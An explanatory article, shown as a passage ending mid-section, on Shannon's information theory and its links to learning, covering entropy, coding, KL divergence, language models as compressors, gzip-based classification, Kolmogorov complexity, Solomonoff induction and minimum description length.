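# Information, compression and intelligence: what information theory explains about learning and what it leaves out

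## Shannon's measure of information

Information theory is a branch of mathematics that measures information and sets limits on how compactly a message can be stored and how fast it can be sent. Claude Shannon, a mathematician and engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories, founded it in 1948 with *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, a paper about telegraphs, telephones and television. Within a few years psychologists and statisticians were using it, and some researchers in artificial intelligence now hold that it explains learning, or even that intelligence is a kind of data compression. Whether they are right depends largely on what the theory's few quantities measure. A source that emits four letters is enough to illustrate most of them.

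### Code length and entropy

Shannon treated a message as a choice from a set of possible messages. Communication equipment has to work for any of them, because its designer cannot know which one will be sent. A choice among N equally likely messages carries log2 N bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. A teletype machine with 32 symbols, for example, needs five binary digits per symbol, since 2^5 = 32. The logarithm makes amounts of information add, so two punched cards store twice as much as one, although the number of possible patterns is squared.

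Real messages are seldom equally likely. Shannon gave the example of a source that emits the letters A, B, C and D with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, each letter independent of the last. Two binary digits per letter are enough to encode them, but a code that gives common letters shorter codewords uses fewer on average. Such a code can be built by listing the letters from most to least probable, cutting the list into two groups of equal probability, writing 0 for the first group and 1 for the second, and repeating inside each group. The engineer R. M. Fano found this method independently. A has half the total probability, so its codeword is 0, and the other three codewords begin with 1. B has half the remaining probability, so its codeword is 10, and C and D get 110 and 111.

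| Letter | Probability | Codeword | Length in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 1/4 | 10 | 2 |
| C | 1/8 | 110 | 3 |
| D | 1/8 | 111 | 3 |

This is a prefix code, meaning that no codeword is the beginning of another, so the receiver needs no gaps between letters. The stream 0111010110 can only be read as 0, 111, 0, 10, 110, which spells ADABC. Bédard (2025) works through this example with the same code in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*.

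Short codewords limit the choice of other codewords. Once 0 stands for A, no other codeword may begin with 0, which rules out half of all possible bit strings. A codeword of length l uses up a share 2^(−l) of the strings. By Kraft's inequality, these shares cannot add up to more than 1. In the table they add up to exactly 1, so no codeword can be shortened without lengthening another. Bédard minimises the average length under this constraint and finds that an outcome of probability p should get a codeword of log2(1/p) bits. This number is the outcome's code length, or surprisal. It is zero for a certain event and three bits for a one-in-eight event.

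The average code length under the best code is the entropy of the source:

H(X) = Σ p(x) log2(1/p(x))

For four letters with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, the entropy is 1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 + 1/8 × 3 + 1/8 × 3 = 1.75 bits per letter, compared with 2 bits for a code that gives every letter the same length. No code that a receiver can decode unambiguously uses fewer than 1.75 bits per letter on average. Entropy is zero when one outcome is certain, and for a given number of outcomes it is highest when they are all equally likely.

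The example is convenient because its probabilities are powers of two, so each letter can be given a whole number of binary digits. A source that emits one letter 90% of the time and another 10% of the time has an entropy of about 0.47 bits, but a code that handles one letter at a time needs at least one binary digit for each. Shannon solved this by encoding long blocks of letters together. With blocks of N letters, the average number of binary digits per letter can come within 1/N of the entropy. Arithmetic coding is a practical descendant of this idea. Shannon also applied the measure to English and estimated that the language is about 50% redundant, counting only patterns that span up to about eight letters. This means that the structure of the language determines roughly half of what an English writer puts down.

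Shannon also derived the formula from three requirements for a measure of uncertainty. It should vary continuously with the probabilities, grow with the number of equally likely outcomes, and give the same total however a choice is split into stages. For example, choosing among three options with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 should involve as much uncertainty as tossing a fair coin and then, half the time, making a further choice at odds of two to one. The entropy is 1.46 bits either way, and only the entropy formula, up to a choice of unit, meets all three requirements. But Shannon relied little on this derivation and wrote that the real justification of the definitions would lie in their implications, chiefly the theorems about codes.

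### Coding with the wrong probabilities

Suppose an engineer does not know the letter frequencies and gives every letter two bits: 00, 01, 10, 11. Two bits is the ideal length for an outcome of probability 1/4, so the engineer has in effect assumed that the four letters are equally common. The cost is 2 bits per letter. When the data come from a distribution P and the code suits a different distribution Q, the average cost is the cross-entropy:

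H(P,Q) = Σ p(x) log2(1/q(x))

The excess over the entropy is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

D(P‖Q) = Σ p(x) log2(p(x)/q(x))

The difference here is 2 − 1.75 = 0.25 bits. Compared with the optimal code, the plain code uses one more bit for A, the same number for B, and one fewer for each of C and D, but A occurs four times as often as either C or D.

Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler introduced the divergence into statistics in 1951, under Shannon's influence. Csiszár explains in *Information Theoretic Methods in Probability and Statistics* that it is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions coincide. Unlike an ordinary distance, it is not symmetric. If Q gives D a probability of zero, the matching code has no codeword for D, and the average code length for a source that does emit D is infinite. If instead the code reserves a three-bit codeword for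 D and the source never emits it, the waste is finite.

D(P‖Q) also has a meaning outside coding. Suppose a statistician must decide whether a long run of n letters came from P or from Q, with a fixed small risk of wrongly rejecting P. Under the best possible test, the risk of wrongly accepting P shrinks roughly as 2^(−nD(P‖Q)). Csiszár calls this result Stein's lemma. At 0.25 bits per letter, the risk halves about every four letters.

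Developers train language models, the systems behind chatbots, to minimise cross-entropy. The model supplies the probabilities q for the next piece of text, and the text itself stands in for P. Training can't change the entropy of the text, so it can lower the cross-entropy only by reducing the KL divergence.

### What a signal reveals about its source

Mutual information measures how many bits, on average, observing one variable saves in describing another. Written out,

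I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

where H(X|Y) is the entropy that X still has, on average, for someone who knows Y. Take a question whose answers, yes and no, are equally likely, and a signal that reports the answer wrongly 10% of the time. Before the signal the receiver is short of one bit. After it, one answer has probability 0.9 and the other 0.1, which leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty. The signal has therefore carried about 0.53 bits.

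A binary signal that is right nine times in ten carries less than 0.9 bits, because the receiver does not know which signals are wrong. Shannon gave the example of a channel that carries 1,000 binary digits a second and garbles 1% of them. Subtracting the errors gives 990 bits a second, but the true rate is 919. If the noise is so bad that the output is unrelated to the input, half of the digits still come out right by chance, but no information gets through, and the receiver could do as well by tossing a coin. The difference between 1,000 and 919, 81 bits a second, is the least that an observer who saw both ends of the line would have to send to correct the errors.

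Mutual information is symmetric, so the signal carries as much information about the answer as the answer does about the signal. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) also expresses it as a KL divergence, which can be checked on the example. A code that treats the answer and signal as unrelated gives all four combinations equal probability and uses 2 bits for the pair. The best code for the pair needs only 1.47 bits on average, and the difference of 0.53 bits is the mutual information.

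The reduction in uncertainty is an average, so a single observation can leave the receiver less certain than before. Suppose the true answer is "yes" only one time in ten, and the 90%-reliable signal is "yes". The prior odds of 1 to 9 cancel the signal's odds of 9 to 1, so "yes" and "no" are now equally likely, and the receiver's uncertainty rises from 0.47 bits to 1 bit. Averaged over all the signals that might arrive, uncertainty still falls, from 0.47 bits to about 0.26.

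What can the receiver do to squeeze more out of a signal? Nothing, by this measure. If Z depends on the source X only through the signal Y, then

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y)

This is the data processing inequality, and its proof takes a few lines. One can count the information that Y and Z jointly carry about X in two orders, either Z's information first and then whatever Y adds, or Y's first and then whatever Z adds. The totals must agree. Since Z depends on X only through Y, it adds nothing once Y is known, so Z alone cannot carry more information about X than Y alone. For instance, passing the 10%-error signal through a second relay with the same fault raises the error rate to 18% and cuts the information to about 0.32 bits. A processor with a second source of its own, such as another reading of the same question, can add information, because its output no longer depends on X only through Y. Reversible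 processing loses no information. A scrambled photograph holds as many bits about the scene as the clear one, provided someone could undo the scrambling, although a person looking at it would learn much less.

### What the measure was built for

Shannon stated the problem as that of reproducing at one point a message selected at another. Messages often have meaning, the paper conceded, but "these semantic aspects of communication are irrelevant to the engineering problem." That was a sound decision for a telephone company, which has to deliver nonsense as faithfully as sense. It has odd results if one expects the measure to track what the word "information" ordinarily suggests. A code based on letter frequencies spends the same number of bits on "dog" as on "god", a pair that *Theoretical Unification of the Fractured Aspects of Information* (2024) uses to argue that Shannon never defined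 information at all, or separated it from uncertainty. The measure also belongs to the source and says nothing about a single message taken alone. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, point out that a source with only two possible messages has an entropy of at most one bit, however intricate each of the two may be. (Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string, fills that gap.)

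Warren Weaver sorted the problems of communication into three levels in his companion essay for the book version of the theory, Shannon and Weaver (1949), *The Mathematical Theory of Communication*. Level A is the technical problem of how accurately the symbols arrive. Level B is how well they convey the intended meaning, and level C is whether the meaning received affects conduct in the way the sender wanted. The mathematics applies in the first instance only to level A.

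The theory spread to other fields all the same, and by 1956 Shannon was uneasy. In *The Bandwagon*, a short editorial for fellow information theorists, he complained that the subject had "been ballooned to an importance beyond its actual accomplishments" and noted applications in biology, psychology, linguistics, economics and the theory of organisation (Shannon, 1956). He argued that its core is a strictly deductive branch of mathematics, and that nobody can apply it to another field just by translating words. Whether a human being sometimes behaves like an ideal decoder, for example, has to be tested by experiment under many conditions. Shannon still expected many of the concepts to prove useful elsewhere and found some early results promising, although people often quote the editorial as a flat prohibition.

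In *Claims that information is fundamental are mistaken*, the philosopher of science John D. Norton (2026) disputes a speculation by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that information may be as fundamental as mass and energy. Norton argues that the entropy formula only measures how spread out a probability distribution is, much as the variance does, and that its appearance in both thermodynamics and communication does not show a deep link between them. He is writing about physics, but his point also applies to learning. In communication, entropy has a definite meaning because theorems relate it to the length of codes, and anyone who uses it elsewhere has to establish a comparable connection.

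Researchers in other fields took up Shannon's measure with mixed success. Psychologists were first. Xiong and Proctor (2018), in *Information Processing*, found no entries for "information theory" in the main psychology database before 1950 and 153 from 1950 to 1956. Experimenters showed that people's reaction time grows with the logarithm of the number of equally likely alternatives, but entropy was not enough to support a theory of human performance. Sayood (2018), in *Information Theory and Cognition*, describes a backlash that halted most of the work until a revival in recent decades. The ideas took hold more firmly in statistics, through the KL divergence and later through methods that choose the hypothesis giving the shortest description of the data. Shannon attended the 1956 Dartmouth seminar that launched artificial intelligence as a field, and David MacKay's textbook *Information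 Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms* presents information theory and machine learning as two parts of one subject.

Three claims of increasing strength came out of this exchange of ideas. The most modest is that learning is compression, in that learning from data means finding regularities that allow the data to be described more briefly. Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026), in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, call this idea a powerful principle and also, at times, an informal analogy. It stays close to Shannon's theory, because a learner that assigns the data a higher probability can encode them in fewer bits.

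A bolder claim is that good representations are compressed. A representation is an internal variable that a system computes from its input and uses in place of that input. On this view, a good representation keeps the bits relevant to the task and discards the rest. Shannon's theory does not define the task, so someone has to specify it.

The boldest claim is that intelligence is compression, so a system that compresses its experience better is more intelligent. An intelligent system also has to understand what its messages are about and decide what to do, so the claim extends to Weaver's levels B (meaning) and C (effect on conduct).

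## Why predicting and compressing are the same task

An outcome of probability p has an ideal code length of log2(1/p) bits, so anyone who predicts data well should be able to store it in little space. These ideal lengths are rarely whole numbers, but arithmetic coding avoids the problem by giving the whole message a single codeword.

### From predictions to a compressed file

Suppose a source emits A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2, each letter independent of the last. An arithmetic coder represents a message as an interval of numbers between 0 and 1 and narrows the interval with every letter. If the next letter is A, the coder keeps the lower 80% of the current interval, and if it is B, the upper 20%. For the message AAB:

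| Letter | Interval | Width |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | [0, 1) | 1 |
| A | [0, 0.8) | 0.8 |
| A | [0, 0.64) | 0.64 |
| B | [0.512, 0.64) | 0.128 |

The final width is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128, which is the probability of the message, so the ideal code length is log2(1/0.128) = 2.97 bits. To get an actual codeword, the coder repeatedly halves the interval from 0 to 1, writing 1 when it keeps the upper half and 0 when it keeps the lower. The digits 100 stand for [0.5, 0.625), which starts below the message's interval at 0.512. Adding a 1 gives 1001, which is the codeword because its interval, [0.5625, 0.625), lies inside the message's.

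The decoder reverses the steps. The number 0.5625 is in the lower 80% of [0, 1), so the first letter is A. It is also in the lower 80% of [0, 0.8), which gives another A, and in the upper 20% of [0, 0.64), which gives B. To stop after three letters, the decoder also needs the message length or an end marker from the sender.

Four bits for three letters is worse than one bit per letter, but the overhead is at most 2 bits per message, however long the message is. A thousand letters from this source take about 722 bits on average, plus at most 2, while a letter-by-letter code would take 1,000.

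The probabilities can also change from one letter to the next, provided the decoder can compute the same ones from the text it has already recovered. A language model supplies such probabilities, because it uses the text so far to assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The width of the final interval is the product of the probabilities the model gave to the actual tokens, so the code length is the sum of log2(1/p) over those tokens. If the model gave three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/2, the text takes 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 bits. A better model that gave the middle token 1/2 would save one bit.

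That sum, averaged over the tokens, is the loss that developers minimise when they train a language model. (Software usually reports it in natural logarithms, and multiplying by 1.44 converts it to bits.) The expected loss on new text, called the cross-entropy, is therefore an average code length, so lowering it makes the model a better compressor.

Any prefix code can also be converted into a predictor. If its decoder is fed random coin flips, it outputs a message with an L-bit codeword whenever the first L flips match that codeword, which happens with probability 2^(−L). The code therefore gives the message a probability of at least 2^(−L), and a predictor that uses these probabilities has a loss of at most L bits on it. For example, the codeword 1001 gives AAB a probability of at least 1/16. The probability can be higher because some runs of flips may match no codeword, and their probability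 can be assigned to any message.

### Language models as compressors

Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, measured how well language models compress data. They combined arithmetic coding with Meta's Llama 2 and with Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model whose largest version has 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Without further training, the models compressed a gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, greyscale image patches and recorded speech, in chunks of 2,048 bytes. The researchers compared them with gzip, a standard program that replaces a repeated stretch of data with a reference to its earlier occurrence, the stronger LZMA2, and two specialised formats, PNG for images and FLAC for audio.

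Compressed size as a percentage of the original, lower being better:

| Compressor | Text | Images | Speech | Text, with the model's size included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 | 32.3 |
| LZMA2 | 23.0 | 57.9 | 29.9 | 23.0 |
| PNG | 42.9 | 58.5 | 32.2 | 42.9 |
| FLAC | 89.5 | 61.9 | 30.9 | 89.5 |
| Small model trained on Wikipedia (3.2 million parameters) | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 | 17.7 |
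| Llama 2 (7 billion) | 8.9 | 53.4 | 23.1 | 1,408.9 |
| Chinchilla (70 billion) | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 | 14,008.3 |

Chinchilla beat PNG on images and FLAC on speech, although it was trained on text. The paper's abstract gives even lower figures for it, 43.4% of the original size for images and 16.4% for speech. The researchers attribute Chinchilla's results to its ability to learn the statistics of a chunk while processing it, and compression did improve with longer sequences. The small model, trained only on Wikipedia, more than doubled the size of images and speech. No compressor shrank random bytes, and none can shrink every file, because there are fewer short files than long ones.

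The first three columns leave out the size of the model, which a receiver needs to decode the file. At two bytes per parameter, Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes, which makes the package 140 times as large as the text. When the model is counted, gzip easily beats Chinchilla, and only the small language model in the table still beats gzip. Strictly, the bits for the parameters do belong in the total, as *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024), a study that relates compression to benchmark scores, acknowledges. But they can be left out if the question is how well a trained model predicts new text, because we can assume that the sender and receiver already have the model. They have to be counted if the question is how briefly the data can be described, since otherwise a programmer could put the whole file in the decoder and send nothing.

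The text result also calls for caution because Chinchilla's training data included Wikipedia, and memorised articles may partly explain its 8.3%. Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, largely removed this worry by testing Alibaba's Qwen3 models on a megabyte of news published a year after their release. The 14-billion-parameter version compressed the news to 0.60 bits per byte, or 7.5% of the original size, while gzip needed 3.03 bits per byte. Including the weights at one byte each raises the model's figure to about 112,000 bits per byte, but the size of the weights is fixed, so it matters less as the file grows. Greene estimates that the smallest version, with 600 million parameters, would overtake zstd, a modern general-purpose compressor, on files larger than about 2.9 gigabytes. Speed is another problem. Kipf, Schmidt and colleagues, in *Waiting to Decompress*, describe the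 models as painfully slow and complain that recent papers on compressing with them left out running time.

### Which compressors make good predictors

The coin-flip argument gives a probability for each complete message, but a language model has to predict the next token. Converting one into the other means adding up the probabilities of every message that begins with the text so far, and there are too many to add one by one. Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026) worked out in *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* when an efficient algorithm, one whose running time grows no faster than some power of the message length, can still make this conversion.

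Their answer depends on alphabetical order. A compressor is monotone, or order-preserving, if alphabetically earlier messages get alphabetically earlier codewords. Arithmetic coding has this property because it lays out the intervals in alphabetical order. In the example above, AAA, AAB and ABA get the codewords 0, 1001 and 1011.

Mazor and colleagues compare predictors and compressors by their excess, the average number of bits per message by which a predictor's loss or a compressor's output length exceeds the entropy. Arithmetic coding turns an efficient predictor with excess δ into an efficient monotone compressor with excess at most δ + 2. Conversely, an efficient monotone compressor with excess δ yields an efficient predictor with excess at most δ. The two are therefore equivalent to within 2 bits over the whole message.

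To count the words in a dictionary that begin with "str", a reader only has to find the first and the last, but in a shuffled list they would have to check every entry. A monotone code keeps messages in order, so the runs of coin flips that decode to messages with a given beginning form one unbroken stretch. A computer can find each end of the stretch by repeated halving, in about as many steps as the longest codeword has bits. The stretch's share of all possible runs is the probability of that beginning. Dividing the share for "the text so far plus this token" by the share for "the text so far" gives the probability of the token.

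If one-way functions exist, the equivalence can fail for other compressors. A one-way function is easy to compute, but no efficient algorithm, given its output for a random input, can find an input that produces that output, except with negligible probability. Multiplying two large primes is a well-known candidate. Modern cryptography depends on one-way functions, but nobody has proved that they exist. A proof would also show that P ≠ NP.

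A predictor with limited computation may need more bits to encode a string than a compressor does. Let f be a one-way permutation, meaning a one-way function that maps the n-bit strings one-to-one onto themselves. Pick x at random and write down f(x) followed by x, which makes a string of 2n bits. A compressor can store x in n bits, and the decompressor can recompute f(x). No code does better on average, because x is random. A predictor working from left to right uses n bits to encode f(x), which is itself random. Since the whole string has only n bits of entropy, a predictor with unlimited computation would need no more bits for x. But predicting x from f(x) means inverting f, so an efficient predictor needs additional bits. In Shannon's sense f(x) carries all n bits of information about x, but a learner with limited computation cannot use them to recover x. If the string listed x first,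 the predictor could compute f(x) from it and would need no additional bits.

This example does not show how many extra bits the predictor uses, since a one-way permutation may still reveal many of the bits of x. Mazor and colleagues therefore use a pseudorandom generator g, which stretches n random bits into 2n bits that no efficient test can tell from truly random ones. Cryptographers can build such a generator from any one-way function. The string is now g(x) followed by x, and storing only x still compresses it perfectly, to n bits. An efficient predictor does hardly better on g(x) than on 2n coin flips, so it uses about 2n bits on that part alone. The excess is about n bits and grows with the string, so no constant bounds it.

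If one-way functions do not exist, any efficient compressor with an efficient decoder can be turned into a predictor that is approximately as good. The exact dividing line is whether a slightly weaker kind of one-way function exists, one that is hard to invert at infinitely many input lengths but not necessarily at every length. The counterexample is an artificial string. It rules out only a conversion method that works for every compressor, and leaves open how well any particular compressor predicts ordinary text.

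### What gzip can learn

Delétang and colleagues turned gzip into a text predictor. They compressed the text so far together with each possible next byte, and treated the bytes that gave shorter results as more probable. Given a passage of Wikipedia about the House of Lords, gzip continued with strings of random-looking letters, while even the smallest Chinchilla model wrote fluent sentences about peers.

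Part of the trouble is that the recipe makes a new error at every token, as Mazor and colleagues point out. Suppose a source emits 0 with probability 0.6 and 1 with probability 0.4. Code lengths are whole numbers, so the implied weights are powers of two and cannot match these probabilities. If the two symbols come out as equally likely, the predictor loses about 0.03 bits per symbol, or 290 bits over 10,000 symbols. Gzip also measures its output in whole bytes, so adding one character often leaves the length unchanged, and many candidates tie.

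In *Can gzip be a language model?*, Barry (2026) got better text from gzip by looking further ahead. The program gives gzip a sample of Shakespeare, keeps a handful of the most compressible continuations, extends each by every possible byte, and chooses one only after a whole span. The output looks like a play, with speakers' names in capitals, plausible line breaks and phrases such as "Pray now, nocamest thou to a morsel", but it makes no sense. No method of generating text from gzip is likely to match language models, because gzip finds only exact repeats within the last 32 kilobytes. On Greene's news text, gzip needed five times as many bits as the largest Qwen3 model, and a predictor that matched gzip's code lengths would do that much worse.

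Sorting texts into categories asks less of a compressor. Cilibrasi and Vitanyi, in *Clustering by Compression*, measure how alike two files are by compressing them together. If C(x) is the compressed length of x, and xy is the two files joined end to end, the normalised compression distance is

NCD(x,y) = (C(xy) − min{C(x), C(y)}) / max{C(x), C(y)}

The numerator is the number of bytes by which the compressed size of the two files together exceeds the smaller of their separate compressed sizes. It is small when the files share patterns. If two files compress to 4 bytes each and to 5 together, their distance is (5 − 4)/4 = 0.25. If a third file compresses to 5 bytes alone and to 8 together with the first, its distance from the first is (8 − 4)/5 = 0.80. With an ideal compressor, the measure would be based on Kolmogorov complexity, which no program can compute.

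Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, used this distance to classify texts by topic. Their method finds the labelled texts closest to a new one and gives it the most common label among them. It requires no training, yet they reported that it beat BERT, a widely used neural language model from Google, on all five datasets that differed from BERT's training data. Four of those datasets were in languages with few digital resources.

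The result drew a great deal of attention, but much of the reported advantage did not hold up when checked. The method classified each text by its two nearest neighbours, which often had different labels, and the scoring counted a tie as correct if either label was right. Opitz (2023), in *Gzip versus bag-of-words for text classification*, broke ties at random, and gzip's average accuracy over seven datasets fell from 82.0% to 73.0%, against 88.1% for BERT. Counting the words that two texts share did slightly better than gzip, at 74.4%. Opitz left out an eighth dataset because its training and test texts appeared to be identical. In a later blog post, *gzip+kNN*, the original paper's lead author agreed that the method was overhyped and that the published scores were an upper bound. With random tie-breaking and only five labelled examples per category, gzip still beat the other methods in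 the original paper on four datasets. It may therefore be useful when labelled data are scarce, although a simple classifier trained on word counts did better in Opitz's tests with five examples.

If the method works because of compression, a better compressor should classify better. Hurwitz, Nicholas and Raff (2024), in *Neural Normalized Compression Distance and the Disconnect Between Compression and Classification*, tested this by replacing gzip with small language models. One of them, with 169 million parameters, compressed news stories and encyclopedia entries to about 25% of their size, not counting the model, while gzip compressed them to 79% and 82% respectively. Yet the language model classified the news stories more accurately than gzip and the encyclopedia entries less accurately, and two other language models showed the same pattern. LZMA made these short texts longer but classified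 them about as well as gzip.

The distance depends on how much one text helps to compress another, which the overall compression rate doesn't measure. A language model may already compress both texts well because of its training, so the first does little to help compress the second. Hurwitz, Raff and Nicholas (2026), in *An Introduction to Compression-Based Machine Learning*, suggest another likely cause: two unrelated texts joined end to end are unlike anything in the model's training data.

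Their survey also tests a method that follows more directly from the equivalence of prediction and compression. It joins all the training texts of one category into a single file B, appends the new text x, and counts the extra bytes after compression, C(Bx) − C(B). It then assigns x to the category that needs the fewest extra bytes. Because a shorter code corresponds to a higher probability, this amounts to choosing the category under which x is most probable. With all the training data, compressors scored 90.6% on news topics, against 92.7% for the best of several ordinary classifiers. They scored higher on Android malware, 93.6% against 85.2%, but much lower on images of handwritten digits, 38.5% against 96.9%.

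The results differ because related malware programs share long runs of identical bytes, the kind of regularity these compressors detect. Two drawings of the same digit look alike to a person but have few exact byte sequences in common. With the compression distance, combining two images by adding them pixel by pixel, instead of placing one after the other, raised accuracy on the digits from 27% to 85%.

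## The shortest description of data

A program of a few lines can print the first million binary digits of π, but gzip cannot shorten a file of them because they contain no long repeats. Shannon's theory is little help here, because its code lengths come from the probabilities of a source and the digits of π are fixed. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently proposed measuring the information in a single object by the length of the shortest program that outputs it.

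### Kolmogorov complexity

The definition needs a fixed universal machine U, an idealised computer that can run any program. In everyday terms, U is a programming language. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program p that makes U print x and stop:

K(x) = min{ |p| : U(p) = x }

Each program has to mark its own end, so the programs form a prefix code. A million zeros have very low complexity, because a short loop prints them and the number "one million" takes only about 20 bits to write. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) shows by counting that most strings have no program much shorter than themselves. By Kraft's inequality, there are at most 2^(n−c) programs of n − c bits or fewer, but there are 2^n strings of n bits. So at most a fraction 2^(−c) of the strings can be shortened by c bits or more, and fewer than one in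 a thousand can be shortened by ten or more.

This explains how a single string can be called random. A fair coin produces 0101010101 and 1001011100 with the same probability, so Shannon's code uses ten bits for either. A very short program can print a million digits of the first pattern, but if the second string continues as a million coin flips, almost certainly no such program can print it.

For ordinary random sources, the two measures nearly agree. If a short program can simulate a source, a typical output has a program not much longer than its Shannon code length, because the program only needs to contain the codeword and a decoder. The converse does not hold, as Goldberg and colleagues note. A string with a short program, such as the digits of π, may compress badly under a particular source-coding scheme.

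K depends on the language, but only up to a constant. Mark Xu, in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, invents a language called python^10, which is Python except that it deletes every letter or digit outside quotation marks unless the programmer types it ten times in a row. Writing a long program this way takes almost ten times as many characters. But Python has a command, exec, that runs quoted text as ordinary code. It is shorter to type exec once, with each letter ten times over, and put the whole program in quotation marks after it. The penalty is a little over 40 characters, however long the program is. The same trick works between any two universal languages U and V, because a program can begin with an interpreter for the other language:

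|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ C

C depends on the two languages and is the same for every x.

No program can compute K(x) for every x. Suppose a 10,000-bit program could. A slightly longer program could then go through all strings in order, compute the complexity of each, and print the first one whose complexity exceeds a million bits. The search loop and the number "one million" might need another 1,000 bits. An 11,000-bit program would then print a string that no program under a million bits can print, which is a contradiction.

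The obvious method, running every program shorter than x to see which of them print it, fails because some programs run for ever and no general procedure can identify them all. Any ordinary compressor gives an upper limit on K(x), namely the size of the compressed file plus the size of the decompressor. A longer search may lower the limit, but in general nobody can tell when it has reached the bottom. (K also allows the shortest program any amount of running time, so researchers who study efficient learning use versions with a time limit.)

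### Solomonoff induction

Solomonoff was interested in prediction. The theory, published in 1964, turns programs into a predictor in the same way that coin flips turned a code into one, with a universal computer in place of the decoder. The probability of a string x is the chance that a program made of coin flips produces output that begins with x:

Q(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|)

The sum covers every program p whose output begins with x, except those that only add bits to the end of a shorter program in the sum. Each extra bit of length halves a program's contribution. The probability that the next bit is b is Q(xb)/Q(x), where xb is x followed by b.

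In an example adapted from *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022), the data are ten zeros and only two programs fit them. One is 10 bits long and prints zeros forever. The other is 15 bits long and prints ten zeros followed by ones. Their weights, 2^(−10) and 2^(−15), are in the ratio 32 to 1, so the next bit is a zero with probability 32/33, or about 97%. If another zero arrives, the second program no longer fits. The true sum covers infinitely many programs. Some of them print the data and then nothing more, so the probabilities of 0 and 1 add up to less than 1 unless they are rescaled.

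Solomonoff proved in 1978 that this predictor makes only a limited amount of error in total. Suppose that the data come from a random source μ, and that the mixture gives μ a weight w. Since Q is a sum that includes w times μ, it follows that for every string x

Q(x) ≥ w μ(x)

Taking logarithms shows that the code length of x under Q exceeds its code length under μ by at most log2(1/w) bits, however long x is. The average of this excess over strings produced by μ is the total KL divergence of the predictions. The weight w is large when U can simulate μ with a short program, so the limit is roughly the length of that program. If 500 bits are enough to describe the source, the predictor uses at most about 500 extra bits over an infinite sequence, or an average of 0.0005 bits per prediction over the first million. Because the total error over infinitely many predictions is finite, the errors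 must shrink towards zero, so the predictions converge to the true probabilities.

The theorem requires that μ be computable, meaning that an algorithm can calculate the source's probabilities to any desired accuracy. Hutter and Muchnik state Solomonoff's result with this condition in *On semimeasures predicting Martin-Löf random sequences*. The theorem covers any theory that a computer can simulate, and the learner need not know which one is true.

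No computer can run Solomonoff's predictor, because it sums over all programs. No computable predictor can give the same guarantee, as the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in 1963. For any predictor that a computer can run, a program can generate a sequence by running the predictor and always choosing a next bit to which it gives a probability of at most 1/2. The predictor loses at least one bit on every digit, although the program, which has a fixed length, describes the whole sequence. The argument does not apply to Solomonoff's predictor only because that predictor is not computable. Solomonoff's predictor has remained a theoretical ideal, on which Marcus Hutter later built AIXI, a model of a perfect agent.

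### Minimum description length

Statisticians get a usable method by searching a family of models that they can encode, in place of all programs. The minimum description length principle, or MDL, is to choose the model M that minimises

L(M) + L(D|M)

where L(M) is the number of bits that describe the model and L(D|M) the number that describe the data once the receiver has the model. Chris Wallace and David Boulton published a forerunner, minimum message length, in 1968, and Jorma Rissanen developed MDL from 1978. Wallace's method is Bayesian, in that the length of the first part comes from a prior probability for each hypothesis. Rissanen looked for codes that do well across a whole family of models without relying on a prior that someone believes. Rissanen also took little from Kolmogorov's theory beyond the idea, and wrote that its role in MDL "is inspirational, only", as Sterkenburg (2016)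 recalls in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*.

Suppose someone tosses a coin 1,000 times and gets 800 heads. As with the source that emitted A 80% of the time, a code based on the right probabilities shortens the message from 1,000 bits to about 722, but here the sender must also state the model, which is the coin's bias. Using more binary digits for the bias brings the encoded tosses closer to 722 bits but makes the description of the model longer.

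| Model | Bits for the model | Bits for the data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Bias to 2 binary digits (3/4) | 2 | 732.0 | 734.0 |
| Bias to 5 binary digits (26/32) | 5 | 722.7 | 727.7 |
| Bias to 10 binary digits (819/1024) | 10 | 721.9 | 731.9 |
| List of every toss | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |

A full count would add a bit or two to say which kind of model the sender chose. The list fits the data perfectly but saves no bits, because all the bits now describe the model instead of the data. This is how MDL penalises a model that only memorises.

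Ten digits are too many because 1,000 tosses do not determine the bias that finely. The share of heads varies by about 1.3 percentage points from one run of 1,000 to the next, so the later digits only record chance. The usual rule is to use about half of log2 n bits for each parameter, given n observations, which here is 5 bits. That rule is for typical cases, and here four digits give the same value because 26/32 equals 13/16, which saves another bit.

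### Two-part and prequential codes

A sender who transmits first the bias and then the tosses is using a two-part code. Such a code is easy to understand but works badly for neural networks. The image collection CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures in ten categories, so listing their labels takes 50,000 × log2 10, or about 166,000 bits. A network with a million parameters at 16 bits each takes 16 million bits, nearly a hundred times as much. By this count the network has compressed nothing, even if it labels new pictures very well. Rounding the parameters more coarsely helps, but someone has to decide how coarsely, and Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* that this decision itself changes the balance between the two parts. The 140 gigabytes that counted against Chinchilla on a gigabyte of Wikipedia are also the first part of a two-part code.

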